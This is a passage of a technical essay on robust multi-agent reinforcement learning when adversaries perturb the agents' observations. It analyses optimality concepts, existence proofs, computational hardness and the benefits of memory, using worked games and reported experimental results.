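$$\pi^i(\cdot\,|\,\rho^i)=\pi^i(\cdot\,|\,s)\quad\text{for every }\rho^i\in\mathcal{P}^i_s.$$

This is the consistency condition. It makes $\pi$ totally optimal, and the proof takes two lines:

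1. No admissible perturbation changes any agent's action probabilities, so $\bar V_\pi(s)$ equals the optimal unperturbed value $V^*(s)$.
2. Against any other policy $\pi'$ the adversaries may simply tell the truth, so $\bar V_{\pi'}(s)\le V_{\pi'}(s)\le V^*(s)=\bar V_\pi(s)$.

In this case Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss from an attack is also zero. In Game A the condition fails because each adversary may show both states. Each agent would have to act the same way on both observations, so the agents' actions could not match in $s_1$ and differ in $s_2$.

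A team can fail under attack even when the same joint actions are optimal in all the states that an adversary might confuse. If we change Game A so that matching actions give a reward of 1 in both states and differing actions give 0, the optimal joint actions are the same in $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose both agents play $a_1$ when they observe $s_1$ and $a_2$ when they observe $s_2$. Their return is 0 if the adversaries always show them different states. A team that always plays $a_1$ satisfies the consistency condition and gets a return of 100.

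A single agent doesn't face this difficulty if the same set of actions is optimal in every state that an adversary might make it confuse, because any action that is optimal for the false state is then also optimal for the true one.

### How common is consistency?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a one-agent theory on this idea in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. They take states to be points in a $d$-dimensional space and let the adversary move the observation by up to $\epsilon$. Their consistency assumption is that, for every true state, all states within $\epsilon$ have the same optimal actions. Under this assumption, they prove that a policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal against the strongest adversary from every state, so robustness would not require giving up any ordinary performance.

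If so, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces such fragile agents. Li and colleagues trace the fragility to how training measures error. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, by reducing the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the optimality equation, averaged over the states the agent visits. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in many very small regions of the state space. The agent rarely enters one by chance, but an adversary can find one close to almost any state. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which this happens for every finite power $p$ used to average the errors. They conclude that training should reduce the largest error instead.

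This was tested on four Atari games, with an adversary who may change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The table compares agents trained on the average error with agents trained on an approximation of the largest error. The attack is projected gradient descent. The last column gives the share of frames in which mathematical bounds on the network guarantee that no admissible perturbation can change the action of an agent trained on the largest error.

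| Game | Average error, no attack | Average error, attacked | Largest error, no attack | Largest error, attacked | Frames with a guaranteed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | $-21.0$ | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.5% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | 1325.5 | 27.0 | 1356.0 | 1356.5 | 96.9% |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,230 | 94.7% |

These results are good evidence that near-consistent policies exist in these games and can play well. The Pong result is the most persuasive because the agent scores 21, the highest possible score, with and without the attack. The proof of total optimality requires the unattacked score to be the best possible, which nobody has shown for the other three games.

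The attacked scores are also only upper bounds on the worst-case score. Both attacks in the main comparison are designed to make the agent's preferred action less likely at each step, without accounting for later steps. The guaranteed actions are stronger evidence, but they don't cover 1.5% to 5.3% of frames. A change of 1/255 is the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so we can infer little from these results about larger perturbations.

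### Where consistency breaks down

Taken literally, the assumption that every state is consistent is very strong. Suppose the states are all the positions of a robot in a room. Any two positions are linked by a chain of positions, each within $\epsilon$ of the next. If neighbours in the chain always share their optimal actions, the same actions must be optimal everywhere in the room. This argument need not apply to video games, because their frames are separate points. Two frames with different optimal actions probably differ by much more than 1/255 in at least one pixel.

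Li and colleagues accept that some states will violate the assumption, but argue that such states are rare. They prove that, if the optimal $Q$ is continuous almost everywhere, every violation lies within $\epsilon$ of either a tie, where several actions are equally good, or a jump in $Q$. From this they estimate that the violations occupy a volume of about $\epsilon^d$, which would be negligible for images with thousands of pixels.

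That estimate is too optimistic. The appendix derives it for a continuous $Q$ with finitely many ties, and gives no measurements to support its claim that practical tasks have almost none. But if $Q$ is continuous, neighbouring regions with different best actions must have ties between them, and in two or more dimensions those ties form a boundary containing infinitely many states.

Take a unit square where "left" is best in the left half and "right" is best in the right half. The violations fill a band of width $2\epsilon$ down the middle. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the band covers 2% of the square, whereas $\epsilon^2$ is 0.01%. Adding more dimensions doesn't shrink the band's share of the volume. Li and colleagues' own theorem on training error includes such a boundary, where states with a total measure of about $2\epsilon$ remain open to attack even as the largest error goes to zero.

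Volume is a poor guide to the damage in any case. An agent may spend much of its time near a boundary, and an adversary may be able to keep it there. On the other hand, a mistake near a tie costs little, because the two actions are almost equally good. Suppose that, for each action, the optimal $Q$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. An agent that takes the best action for a false state within $\epsilon$ of the truth then loses at most $2L\epsilon$ per step: up to $L\epsilon$ because the false state overrates the chosen action, and up to $L\epsilon$ because it underrates the best one. Over a whole run the discounted loss is at most

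$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

or $200L\epsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.99. So in a smooth one-agent problem, the ordinary optimal policy is nearly totally optimal when $\epsilon$ is small enough, even if the consistency assumption fails at some states. The bound gives no protection at a jump in $Q$, such as the edge of a cliff, where one wrong step can cost a great deal.

Later work places the consistency assumption on the adversary instead of the environment. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) defines an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary may show the agent only nearby states that have the same optimal action as the true state. A best policy then exists almost by definition, since an agent that acts optimally on what it sees also acts optimally in the true state. The paper argues that this model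 differs negligibly from the general one in complex environments. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts the adversary in the same way.

Both models are consistent with the non-existence theorem, because the restriction rules out the attacks that the counterexamples depend on. In the one-agent version of Game A, "match" is the only optimal action in $s_1$ and "differ" is the only one in $s_2$, so the restricted adversary would always have to report the true state. Real attackers and faulty sensors are not restricted in this way.

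## Maximising the worst-case value averaged over starting states

A totally optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. Han and colleagues ask for less. They take the distribution of starting states $\Pr(s_0)$, which is already part of the game, and use it to combine a policy's worst-case values into one number, the worst-case expected value:

$$F(\pi)=\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\bar V_\pi(s_0).$$

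A robust agent policy is a joint policy that maximises $F$. The starting state is still drawn at random, and the adversaries control only what the agents observe from then on.

If a game has a totally optimal policy, that policy is also a robust agent policy for every starting distribution. If every state also has a positive starting probability, then every robust agent policy is totally optimal, because a policy that fell short from any state would have a lower average. So in an ordinary MDP, the way the designer weights the states doesn't affect which policies are best, as long as each state gets some weight. But in a state-adversarial game, the weights can change which policy is best.

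### One adversary for every starting state

The definition of $F$ takes a separate minimum for each starting state and then averages. Training against a separate adversary for each starting state would be awkward, but a single adversary is enough:

$$\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)=\min_\chi\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0).$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, since no single adversary policy can lower the value from any state below that state's minimum. The two sides are equal because every fixed $\pi$ has an adversary that is worst from all states at once. If $J(\pi,\chi)$ denotes the average that the adversary minimises on the right, a robust agent policy solves the maximin problem $\max_\pi \min_\chi J(\pi,\chi)$.

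The equality can fail if a rule links what the adversary does in different states. Suppose the team in Game A uses the policy that is optimal without adversaries, in which only agent 2 responds to its observation, and adversary 2 may lie in only one of the two states, which it must pick before play begins. If it lies in $s_1$, the team gets 0 from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$. If it lies in $s_2$, the team gets about 50.25 from $s_1$ and 49.75 from $s_2$. The lowest values from the two states are therefore 0 and about 49.75, which average about 24.9 when the starting states are equally likely, but the team averages 50 whichever state the adversary picks. The state-adversarial game has no such rule, because the admissible set in one state doesn't depend on what the adversary does in another.

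### Why a best policy exists

Han and colleagues prove that a robust agent policy exists in every game with finitely many states and actions. The proof has four steps.

1. **Each period's reward is continuous.** The probability of being in a given state after $t$ steps is a finite sum of products of policy and transition probabilities. The same is true of the expected reward at step $t$, so a small change in either side's policy changes it only slightly.
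2. **The whole return is continuous.** If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, everything after the first $T$ steps contributes at most $\gamma^T R/(1-\gamma)$. In Game A, this is less than 0.005 after 1,000 steps. The bound is the same for all policies, so the finite sums converge uniformly to $J$, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.
3. **The worst case is continuous.** The set of pairs $(\pi,\chi)$ is compact, which for lists of finitely many numbers means closed and bounded. Two joint policies that are close enough therefore have nearly equal returns against every adversary at once, and so nearly equal minima.
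4. **The maximum is attained.** The agents' policies also form a compact set, and the extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum.

In step 4, Han and colleagues say only that the agents' policy set is closed. That doesn't guarantee a maximum, since the whole number line is closed and $f(x)=x$ has no maximum on it. But the policy set is also bounded, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Step 3 can also be proved more simply. Against a fixed memoryless policy, some deterministic adversary is always among the worst, and a finite game has only finitely many deterministic adversaries (16 in Game A). The worst-case value is therefore the minimum of finitely many continuous functions, so it is continuous.

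Step 2 depends on discounting. Suppose we change Game A so that the team never leaves $s_2$ after reaching it, and we score policies by their long-run average reward. The team starts in $s_1$. The adversaries can always show $s_1$, so in the worst case the agents match with the same probability $q$ in both states. For any $q$ above 0, the team eventually reaches $s_2$ and then earns $1-q$ per step. Smaller positive values of $q$ are therefore better, but at $q=0$ the team never leaves $s_1$ and earns nothing, so no memoryless policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving $s_1$ slowly lowers the value, and the best choice is $q\approx0.09$, worth about 82.7.

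Finiteness matters in steps 1 and 4. If an agent can choose any positive whole number $k$ as its action and earns $1-1/k$, every action is worse than the next, so no policy is best. With continuous states, a policy is a function on infinitely many points, and the set of these functions isn't compact in the sense that step 4 needs.

One way to guarantee that an optimal policy exists is to restrict the policies considered. Suppose each agent uses a neural network of fixed size that outputs probabilities for finitely many actions, and that its weights and observations both lie in closed, bounded sets. For the usual continuous networks, a small change in the weights changes the action probabilities only slightly at every observation. With bounded rewards and discounting, the expected return also changes only slightly, whatever the adversary does. The worst-case expected value is therefore continuous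 in the weights, so some setting of the weights maximises it. This value is defined as an infimum rather than a minimum because the adversary may have no exact worst perturbation. The maximising weights give the best network of that size, but policies outside this class may do much better.

### Game A for every starting distribution

Let $m$ be the probability that Game A starts in $s_1$. For every joint policy there is a blind one that does at least as well from both states, so we only need to compare blind policies. With $u=2q-1$ as before, the value formulas give

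$$F=50+\frac{2m-1}{2}\cdot\frac{u}{1+0.99u}.$$

The last fraction increases with $q$, from $-100$ for a team that never matches to about 0.50 for one that always does. If $m$ is below one half, the fraction's coefficient is negative, so the team should minimise the fraction by always choosing different actions, which gives a value of $100(1-m)$. If $m$ is above one half, the team should always match, which gives about $50+0.25(2m-1)$. If $m$ is exactly one half, the coefficient is zero and every blind policy has a value of 50.

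| Probability of starting in $s_1$ | Always differ | Flip coins | Always match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 50 | 49.87 |
| 0.49 | 51 | 50 | 49.99 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.51 | 49 | 50 | 50.01 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 50 | 50.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50.25 |

The best achievable score changes continuously with $m$, but the policy that achieves it changes abruptly. When $m$ moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the robust agent policy's value rises from 0 to 50.25 starting in $s_1$ and falls from 100 to 49.75 starting in $s_2$.

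This makes the concept sensitive to errors in the starting distribution. A designer who estimates $m=0.49$ will choose the policy that always differs, which gains about 1 over always matching if the estimate is right. If the true probability is 0.9, that policy gets 10, while always matching would get 50.2. An imperfect estimate can still be useful, but near the threshold the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss.

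Even with the correct distribution, a policy that maximises the average can do very badly in some runs. At $m=0.49$, the robust agent policy earns nothing in almost half of all runs. Whether this is acceptable depends on the application. A warehouse operator who cares about total output over thousands of runs may not mind, but someone designing a rescue robot probably would.

A more cautious designer could maximise the lowest worst-case value over all starting states, as if the adversary also chose where the game begins. Such a policy always exists in a finite game too, because the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. In Game A, the policy is to flip a coin, which gives 50 from each state. No policy can guarantee more than 50 from both states, because the two values never add up to more than 100. However, the team gets only 50 even when the game always starts in $s_2$,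 where another policy would give it 100.

When the starting state is known, a policy can sometimes be made robust with little or no loss of value. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, test an agent that has 20 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid between opposite corners while avoiding lava. The attacker can interfere only in two zones near the other corners. The ordinary optimal policy has a value of 3 without an attack, but its path enters one of these zones, where false observations lead it into lava and reduce its value to $-100$. The defended policy goes between the zones and still gets 3 under the strongest attack. An agent that started inside a zone would have to act on false observations from the first step, so it might not have the same guarantee.

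### Several best policies, and bad mixtures of them

The existence theorem doesn't guarantee a unique robust agent policy. When Game A always starts in $s_2$, there are two such policies. In one, agent 1 always plays $a_1$ and agent 2 always plays $a_2$, and in the other they swap actions. Both have a value of 100.

Averaging the two policies makes each agent play each action half the time. Because teammates randomise independently, they cannot mix the two plans while keeping their actions different, so their actions match half the time and the team gets 50. This is less than the average of the two policies' values. A concave function's value halfway between two points is at least the average of its values at those points, so the objective isn't concave in the agents' policies.

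A single agent that chooses between "match" and "differ" has the same problem for a different reason. From $s_2$, never matching is worth 100 and always matching is worth 49.75, an average of about 74.9, but matching half the time is worth only 50. The return isn't linear in the probability of matching because the agent uses the same probability at every visit to a state, so that probability also affects which states it visits later.

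### Saddle points and teams without a shared coin

Standard minimax theorems give conditions under which it doesn't matter which side commits first. They typically require an objective that is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, so they don't apply here. If the order does matter, the game has no saddle point, meaning no pair of policies that are best replies to each other.

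Game A still has a saddle point. The adversaries always show $s_1$, the team plays its best blind policy, and neither side can gain by changing. Every two-state game has a saddle point. If an adversary can lie in such a game, it can show the same state whatever the true state is. The team's best reply is a policy in which the deceived agents ignore their observations, so the adversaries cannot influence it. A counterexample therefore needs at least three states.

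Here is one with three agents, who each choose between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The adversary can change only what agent 1 sees, and only in $s_3$.

| True state | Adversary 1 may show | The team earns 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $s_1$ | agent 1 plays $a_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $s_2$ | agent 1 plays $a_2$ |
| $s_3$ | $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ | all three agents play the same action |

All three states are equally likely at the start and at every later step, whatever the agents do. The discount factor is 0.99, so an average reward of 1 per step would give a discounted value of 100.

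If the team commits first, agent 1 should play $a_1$ on reading $s_1$ and $a_2$ on reading $s_2$. This earns the full reward in those two states, but it lets the adversary decide agent 1's action in $s_3$. Agents 2 and 3 don't know which action that will be, so the best they can do is flip a coin each, and both match agent 1 a quarter of the time. The average reward is $(1+1+0.25)/3=0.75$, which gives a guaranteed value of 75. Agent 1 could make itself predictable by playing the same action on both observations, but it would then lose the reward in $s_1$ or $s_2$, and the average would fall to 0.67. Making agent 1 only partly predictable doesn't beat 0.75 either.

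Now suppose the adversary commits first. If it shows $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally often in $s_3$, agents 2 and 3 can both play $a_1$ and will match agent 1 half the time. The average is then $(1+1+0.5)/3$, for a value of about 83.3. Any other mixture gives the team at least as much, because it makes agent 1's action easier to guess or tells agent 1 the true state. The team thus gets 75 if it commits first and at least 83.3 if it commits second. These values would be equal at a saddle point, so no saddle point exists here.

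The team could close this gap with a shared coin that the adversary can't see. Agents 2 and 3 would toss it at each step and play the same action, which would raise the guarantee to 83.3. In game theory, the best guarantee for a team whose members must randomise independently is called its team-maxmin value, which is 75 in this game. When agents 2 and 3 flip separate coins and the adversary mixes equally, the two agents can gain only by changing their policies together.

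A single memoryless agent can have the same problem across time steps. Suppose one agent makes the guesses of agents 2 and 3 in two successive steps, sees the same observation both times, and earns the reward only if both guesses are right. Because it can't remember its first action, it has to draw the second independently. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and Han and colleagues mention in passing that their game can be seen this way.

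A player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising afresh at each decision instead of picking a whole plan at random before play, but a player with imperfect recall can lose a lot. In Game A from $s_2$, tossing one coin at the start to decide between "always differ" and "always match" is worth about 74.9 on average, while tossing a coin at every step is worth 50. When a player can only randomise step by step, even a zero-sum game between one agent and one adversary may have no equilibrium.

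This limits a claim that McMahan and colleagues make about optimal defences. They model the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then replies. They say that when the attacker only wants to reduce the defender's return, the solution is also a Nash equilibrium, so neither side would gain by changing its policy alone. Their definition lets both sides use the whole history. They extend their results to several victims by treating them as one large victim that chooses the joint action, and they acknowledge that the victims may then need to correlate their actions. Memoryless teammates who randomise independently can neither use the history nor correlate their actions. A robust agent policy still gives them the best available guarantee, but it may not be a best reply to the attack they face.

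### How hard it is to compute

The extreme value theorem doesn't give a method for finding the maximum. For a fixed joint policy, the worst-case value can be found by solving an MDP, which is easy when the number of joint perturbations is manageable. Searching over policies is much harder. With five agents, ten states and four actions each, there are $4^{50}$ (about $10^{30}$) deterministic joint policies, and the best policy may not be deterministic.

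McMahan and colleagues prove that the defence problem is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They do this by reducing from the problem of finding a good memoryless policy in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the one-agent version of the Dec-POMDP, which is also hard. They first rewrite the POMDP so that each state $s$ always produces one fixed observation $o(s)$, then allow the attacker to show only $o(s)$ in state $s$. This leaves the attacker no choice, so the best defence is the best policy for the original POMDP.

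Han and colleagues' game doesn't allow this construction because its admissible sets must contain the true state. We can adapt it by adding each observation to the game as an extra state that never occurs, and letting the adversary show either $s$ or $o(s)$. The agent knows the function $o$, so it can respond to $s$ exactly as it responds to $o(s)$ and guarantee the value of the best memoryless policy in the POMDP. It can't guarantee more, because the adversary may always show $o(s)$. Finding a robust agent policy is therefore NP-hard even with one agent, and so also for teams in general.

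McMahan and colleagues state their theorem for approximate solutions too, with any error $\epsilon>0$. For memoryless policies, their proof relies on one earlier result that finding a nearly optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard, and another that finding an exactly optimal stochastic policy is NP-hard. A robust agent policy may need to randomise, and neither result directly covers approximately optimal stochastic policies. The cited results therefore firmly support the hardness of finding an exact robust agent policy, but leave open how hard it is to approximate one.

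The difficulty comes from the falsified observations. McMahan and colleagues show that when the agent sees the true state and the attacker can tamper only with the agent's actions, its rewards or the state itself, an optimal defence against a purely adversarial attacker can be computed in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values. In this setting, the agent and the attacker take turns with full information. If the game has a fixed last step, the agent can work backwards from it, finding the attacker's best reply to each action and choosing the action with the best result for the agent. This method doesn't work under falsified observations because the agent can't choose an action for each true state separately.

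NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so particular games can still be easy, as Game A is. Even in Game A, however, a simple search can get stuck. Suppose the game starts in $s_2$ and both agents choose their actions by flipping coins. If only one agent changes its policy, the actions still match half the time and the value stays at 50. Both policies have to change for the team to reach 100. Practical methods usually improve the agents and the adversaries by gradient steps, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may not converge on problems of this kind.

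### Agents with different rewards

He et al. object that a maximin solution suits a single agent or a team with a common reward, but not agents with their own interests. They prefer an equilibrium in which no agent or adversary can gain by changing only its own policy. They also note that the maximin solution and the Nash equilibrium give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games.

The objection is correct about the definition. With separate rewards there may be no single worst perturbation, and Han and colleagues accept that the worst-case expected value is then not well defined. However, He and colleagues' own proof that their equilibrium exists also needs a common reward, to turn the game into a two-player zero-sum game. Maximin and equilibrium agree in such games, but this doesn't help a memoryless team much, as the three-state example shows.

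One way to adapt the maximin approach, when a designer controls all the agents, is to add up their rewards, with weights if some matter more, and let the adversaries try to minimise the total. The existence theorem applies unchanged because the total is a single reward function. This makes sense for delivery robots that belong to one company but have separate targets. The unweighted total is useless for two agents with exactly opposite rewards, because it is always zero and every policy gets the same score.

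The other way is to give each agent its own guarantee. Agent $i$'s guarantee is its worst-case value under a fixed joint policy when all the adversaries work together against it, averaged over starting states. This is well defined, because the joint adversary again faces an MDP, with agent $i$'s reward in place of the team's. The same proof as before shows that, in a finite game, each agent has a policy that maximises its guarantee when the other agents' policies are fixed. However, the proof doesn't show that all the agents can play best replies at the same time. The usual theorems for that require each agent's guarantee to be at least quasi-concave in its own policy, which it may not be when policies are memoryless. The guarantees are also pessimistic as a group, because the perturbation that is worst for one agent may be good for another, in which case the adversaries can't inflict both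 agents' worst cases at once.

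## What memory changes

A memoryless agent can't tell the first step of a game from the hundredth. In Game A, this limitation alone can halve what a team is able to guarantee.

### Game A with a clock

Suppose Game A always starts in $s_1$ and the agents know which time step it is. Agent 1 always plays $a_1$. Agent 2 plays $a_1$ at the first step and $a_2$ from then on. Their actions match at the first step, which earns 1 and moves the team to $s_2$. After that their actions always differ, which earns 1 at every step. The value is $1+0.99\times100=100$, the highest possible in this game. Neither agent uses its observation, so the adversaries have no influence. Memoryless agents can guarantee at most about 50.25 from $s_1$, by always matching, which earns a reward only every other step.

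A clock is less useful when the agents don't know which state the game starts in. Two copies of Game A could start in different states, one in $s_1$ and the other in $s_2$, with the agents playing the same sequence of joint actions in both.

- If the actions match, the copy in $s_1$ earns 1 and the copy in $s_2$ earns 0, and the two copies swap states.
- If the actions differ, the copy in $s_2$ earns 1 and the copy in $s_1$ earns 0, and both stay where they are.

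The copies are always in different states, and exactly one of them earns 1 at each step. For any plan that ignores observations, the values from the two starting states therefore sum to $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$. Plans that use observations can't guarantee a larger total, because the adversaries can show $s_1$ at every step in both copies, so the agents can't tell the copies apart.

The clock lets the team divide the 100 as it likes, because the agents can work out which copy is in which state and choose which one earns. If the game starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.75, the team can match once and then differ, for a worst-case expected value of 75, compared with 50.13 for the best memoryless policy. If the game starts in $s_1$ with probability one half or less, the clock doesn't improve the result, because always differing is already the best plan.

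### Game A with remembered rewards

In Game A a reward of 1 always leads to $s_2$ and a reward of 0 always leads to $s_1$, so an agent that remembers the last reward knows the current state, whatever its adversary shows it. This assumes that the agents receive the true reward while they play. The adversaries in a state-adversarial game can't falsify rewards, but a deployed team may not receive any.

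Only the first step is then uncertain. Let $q$ be the probability that the actions match at that step. Afterwards agent 1 always plays $a_1$, while agent 2 plays $a_1$ after a reward of 0 and $a_2$ after a reward of 1. The team earns 1 at every step from the second onwards, so

$$V(s_1)=q+0.99\times100=99+q,\qquad V(s_2)=(1-q)+0.99\times100=100-q.$$

Agents that match at the first step guarantee 100 from $s_1$ and 99 from $s_2$, while agents that differ guarantee 99 from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$. No policy guarantees 100 from both states. If the adversaries show the same observations at the first step in either state, the agents match with the same probability in both, so the two first rewards add up to 1 on average. Later rewards are worth at most 99 from each state, so the values from the two states add up to at most 199, less than the 200 needed.

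| What the agents can use | Best guarantee from $s_1$ | Best guarantee from $s_2$ | Highest total for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 50.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Observations and a clock | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Observations, a clock and past rewards | 100 | 100 | 199 |

Han and colleagues proved that Game A has no totally optimal policy among memoryless ones, and the last row extends this to policies with memory. A totally optimal policy would need a total of 200. A team that remembers rewards falls 1 short of that, while memoryless agents fall about 50 short. The clock alone makes the conflict worse because it raises the best guarantee from $s_1$ without raising the total.

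Remembering rewards also greatly reduces the loss from assuming the wrong starting distribution. If a memoryless team plans for $s_1$ with probability 0.49 but the true probability is 0.9, it gets 10. A team whose agents first choose different actions, then use the rewards they remember to choose later ones, gets 99.1 out of a possible 99.9.

### When the past doesn't reveal the state

Memory is unusually helpful in Game A. But in the three-agent game that has no saddle point, nature draws a new state at every step, so past rewards give no information about the current state. In $s_3$, agents 2 and 3 must guess agent 1's action, which the adversary controls. They can guarantee 75 if they randomize independently, or 83.3 if they share a random signal hidden from the adversary.

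Agents 2 and 3 could use past rewards as a shared coin. Both start with $a_1$, and both switch actions whenever the team earns nothing. Against a memoryless adversary this works almost as well as a real shared coin, with a value of at least about 83.3. But an adversary that remembers the rewards can predict which action they will play next and make agent 1 play the other one. The team then never earns anything in $s_3$, and its value falls to 66.7, below what it had without memory. Testing this team only against memoryless adversaries would badly overstate its robustness.

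The team can still use memory to beat 75 if the adversary doesn't see agents 2 and 3's actions. At a visit to $s_3$, these two agents flip separate coins to choose their actions. If the team earns nothing, agent 2 repeats its action at the next visit and agent 3 switches. Earning nothing rules out one of the four coin results, the one in which both agents matched agent 1. Of the three that remain, one now makes both agents play $a_1$, one makes both play $a_2$, and one makes them differ. Whatever agent 1 does, both match it with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. They flip fresh coins at the visit after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, this guarantees about 76.2, even if the adversary knows the plan and remembers every state and reward.

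### Equilibria with a window of observations

He and colleagues define an equilibrium for policies with limited memory. Agent $i$ chooses its action from the last $h$ perturbed states it was shown, and its adversary chooses the next perturbed state from the last $h$ true states:

$$\pi^i_h(a^i_t\,|\,\rho^i_t,\dots,\rho^i_{t-h+1}),\qquad \chi^i_h(\rho^i_t\,|\,s_t,\dots,s_{t-h+1}).$$

A profile of such policies is a history-dependent robust equilibrium if, from every state, no agent or adversary can gain by changing only its own policy. With $h=1$, this is the memoryless definition.

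For memoryless policies in finite games with a shared reward, He et al. state a theorem that the values satisfy a Bellman equation with exactly one solution and that an equilibrium exists. They claim that the whole theorem also holds for policies that use a history window of any finite length $h$. They argue that a finite window has finitely many possible contents, so they can treat it as a larger state and repeat the memoryless proof.

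The proof doesn't establish this. It scores each step by the immediate reward plus a value $v(s')$ that depends only on the next true state, but the future also depends on what the agents remember. Under the clock plan in Game A, $s_1$ is worth 100 at the first step and 0 at any later one, so no single number $v(s_1)$ is right. The proof also solves a separate game for each window of true states. The agents can't see the true states, so the proof may assign them different policies in situations that look identical to them. The memoryless proof has the same problem, because it solves a separate game for each true state.

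The window contains observations but no rewards. In Game A, the adversaries can fill it with $s_1$, so the total guarantee stays at 100. If the agents can tell from an incomplete window that the game has just begun, $h=2$ is enough for them to follow the plan of matching once and then differing.

Agents may also reach an equilibrium in which they don't benefit from memory. Suppose both agents in Game A remember every reward but still flip coins at every step. As in the memoryless game, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Its value is 50 from each state, although the agents could guarantee at least 99 from both states if they changed their policies together.

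The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. He et al. compared policies with $h=4$ to memoryless policies on five simulated tasks, using the same training settings for both. They trained the policies with their actor-critic method, which trains agents and adversaries together. The table gives the mean and variance of the episode reward over ten runs.

| Task | Last four observations | Current observation only |
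|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | $-52.83$ (1.51) | $-54.75$ (3.03) |
| Cooperative navigation | $-208.19$ (1.68) | $-210.41$ (1.13) |
| Physical deception | 7.72 (0.33) | 5.71 (0.19) |
| Keep away | $-20.69$ (0.09) | $-21.18$ (0.14) |
| Predator prey | 7.10 (0.17) | 6.12 (0.24) |

The policies with memory did better on all five tasks, and every gap was close to three standard errors or larger. The improvement was about 35% in physical deception and 16% in predator prey, where some agents have opposing goals, but about 3.5% and 1% on the two fully cooperative tasks, which are the closest to a state-adversarial game. Recent positions can help an agent predict an opponent even when nobody falsifies them, so some of the gain in the first two tasks may have little to do with robustness.

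### Recurrent policies

A recurrent network updates a summary of its observations at each step, so it doesn't need a fixed window. Zhang and colleagues tested such networks for single agents in their 2021 work on learned attackers. They expected memory to help because a fixed adversary turns the problem into a POMDP, where the best policy usually depends on history.

They first tried it in the small gridworld for which they had computed an exact adversary. A POMDP solver found a controller with only eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack. However, the solver optimized the controller against one fixed adversary, and an adversary that responded to the new controller might do more damage.

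For the simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, in alternation with a learned attacker (the ATLA method). They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. Each score below is the lowest average reward across six types of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM |
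|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 1259 | 2213 | 3219 |
| Ant | $-872$ | $-513$ | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | $-660$ | $-886$ | 2170 | 2485 |

Memory helped little when agents trained without an attacker, and on HalfCheetah the LSTM did worse. With ATLA, memory raised scores under attack on every robot, although the HalfCheetah gain is within the noise between episodes. It also raised scores without an attack by 349 to 928 points. On every robot except Walker2d, this gain was larger than the gain under attack. Memory may have done more to reduce the loss in ordinary performance from adversarial training than to make the agents robust to attack.

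Memory also didn't replace other defences. On Ant, the LSTM scored 716 under attack, and adding a penalty for actions that change sharply when the observation changes slightly raised this to 3765. An agent trained with the penalty but without memory or a learned attacker scored 2511.

### Keeping track of the possible true states

An agent can also use its history explicitly, by working out which true states are still possible. Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells and an adversary may shift its reported position by at most one. If the robot reads 5, it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. After moving one cell to the right, it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If it reads 5 again, only cells 5 and 6 fit both readings. To do this, the agent needs to know the admissible sets but not how the adversary chooses false readings from them.

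The robot can then act pessimistically. For each action, it finds the lowest return over the cells that remain possible, and it picks the action whose lowest return is highest. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines beliefs about the true state with this general kind of pessimistic learning for a single agent.

How much the belief helps depends on the adversary. An adversary that knew the robot's reasoning would show 6 instead of 5 at the second step, leaving all three cells possible. In Game A, the observations never rule out either state, but a single reward rules one out.

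An agent that assumes the worst about the current state can also overestimate its guaranteed return if it assumes it will see later states correctly. Suppose the agents in Game A estimate returns as if they will see the true state from the next step on. The right action is then worth 100 and the wrong one 99, so either choice seems to guarantee 99. This is correct if the agents remember rewards, but if they don't, no policy can guarantee more than 50 from both states.

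Teammates who receive different observations may form different beliefs about the state. One robot may have narrowed the true state to 5 or 6, while another has narrowed it to 4 or 5. Each can choose a cautious action for the states it considers possible, but the two actions may still work badly together. To coordinate, each robot would have to reason about what its teammate has observed as well as about the state.

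### What memory costs

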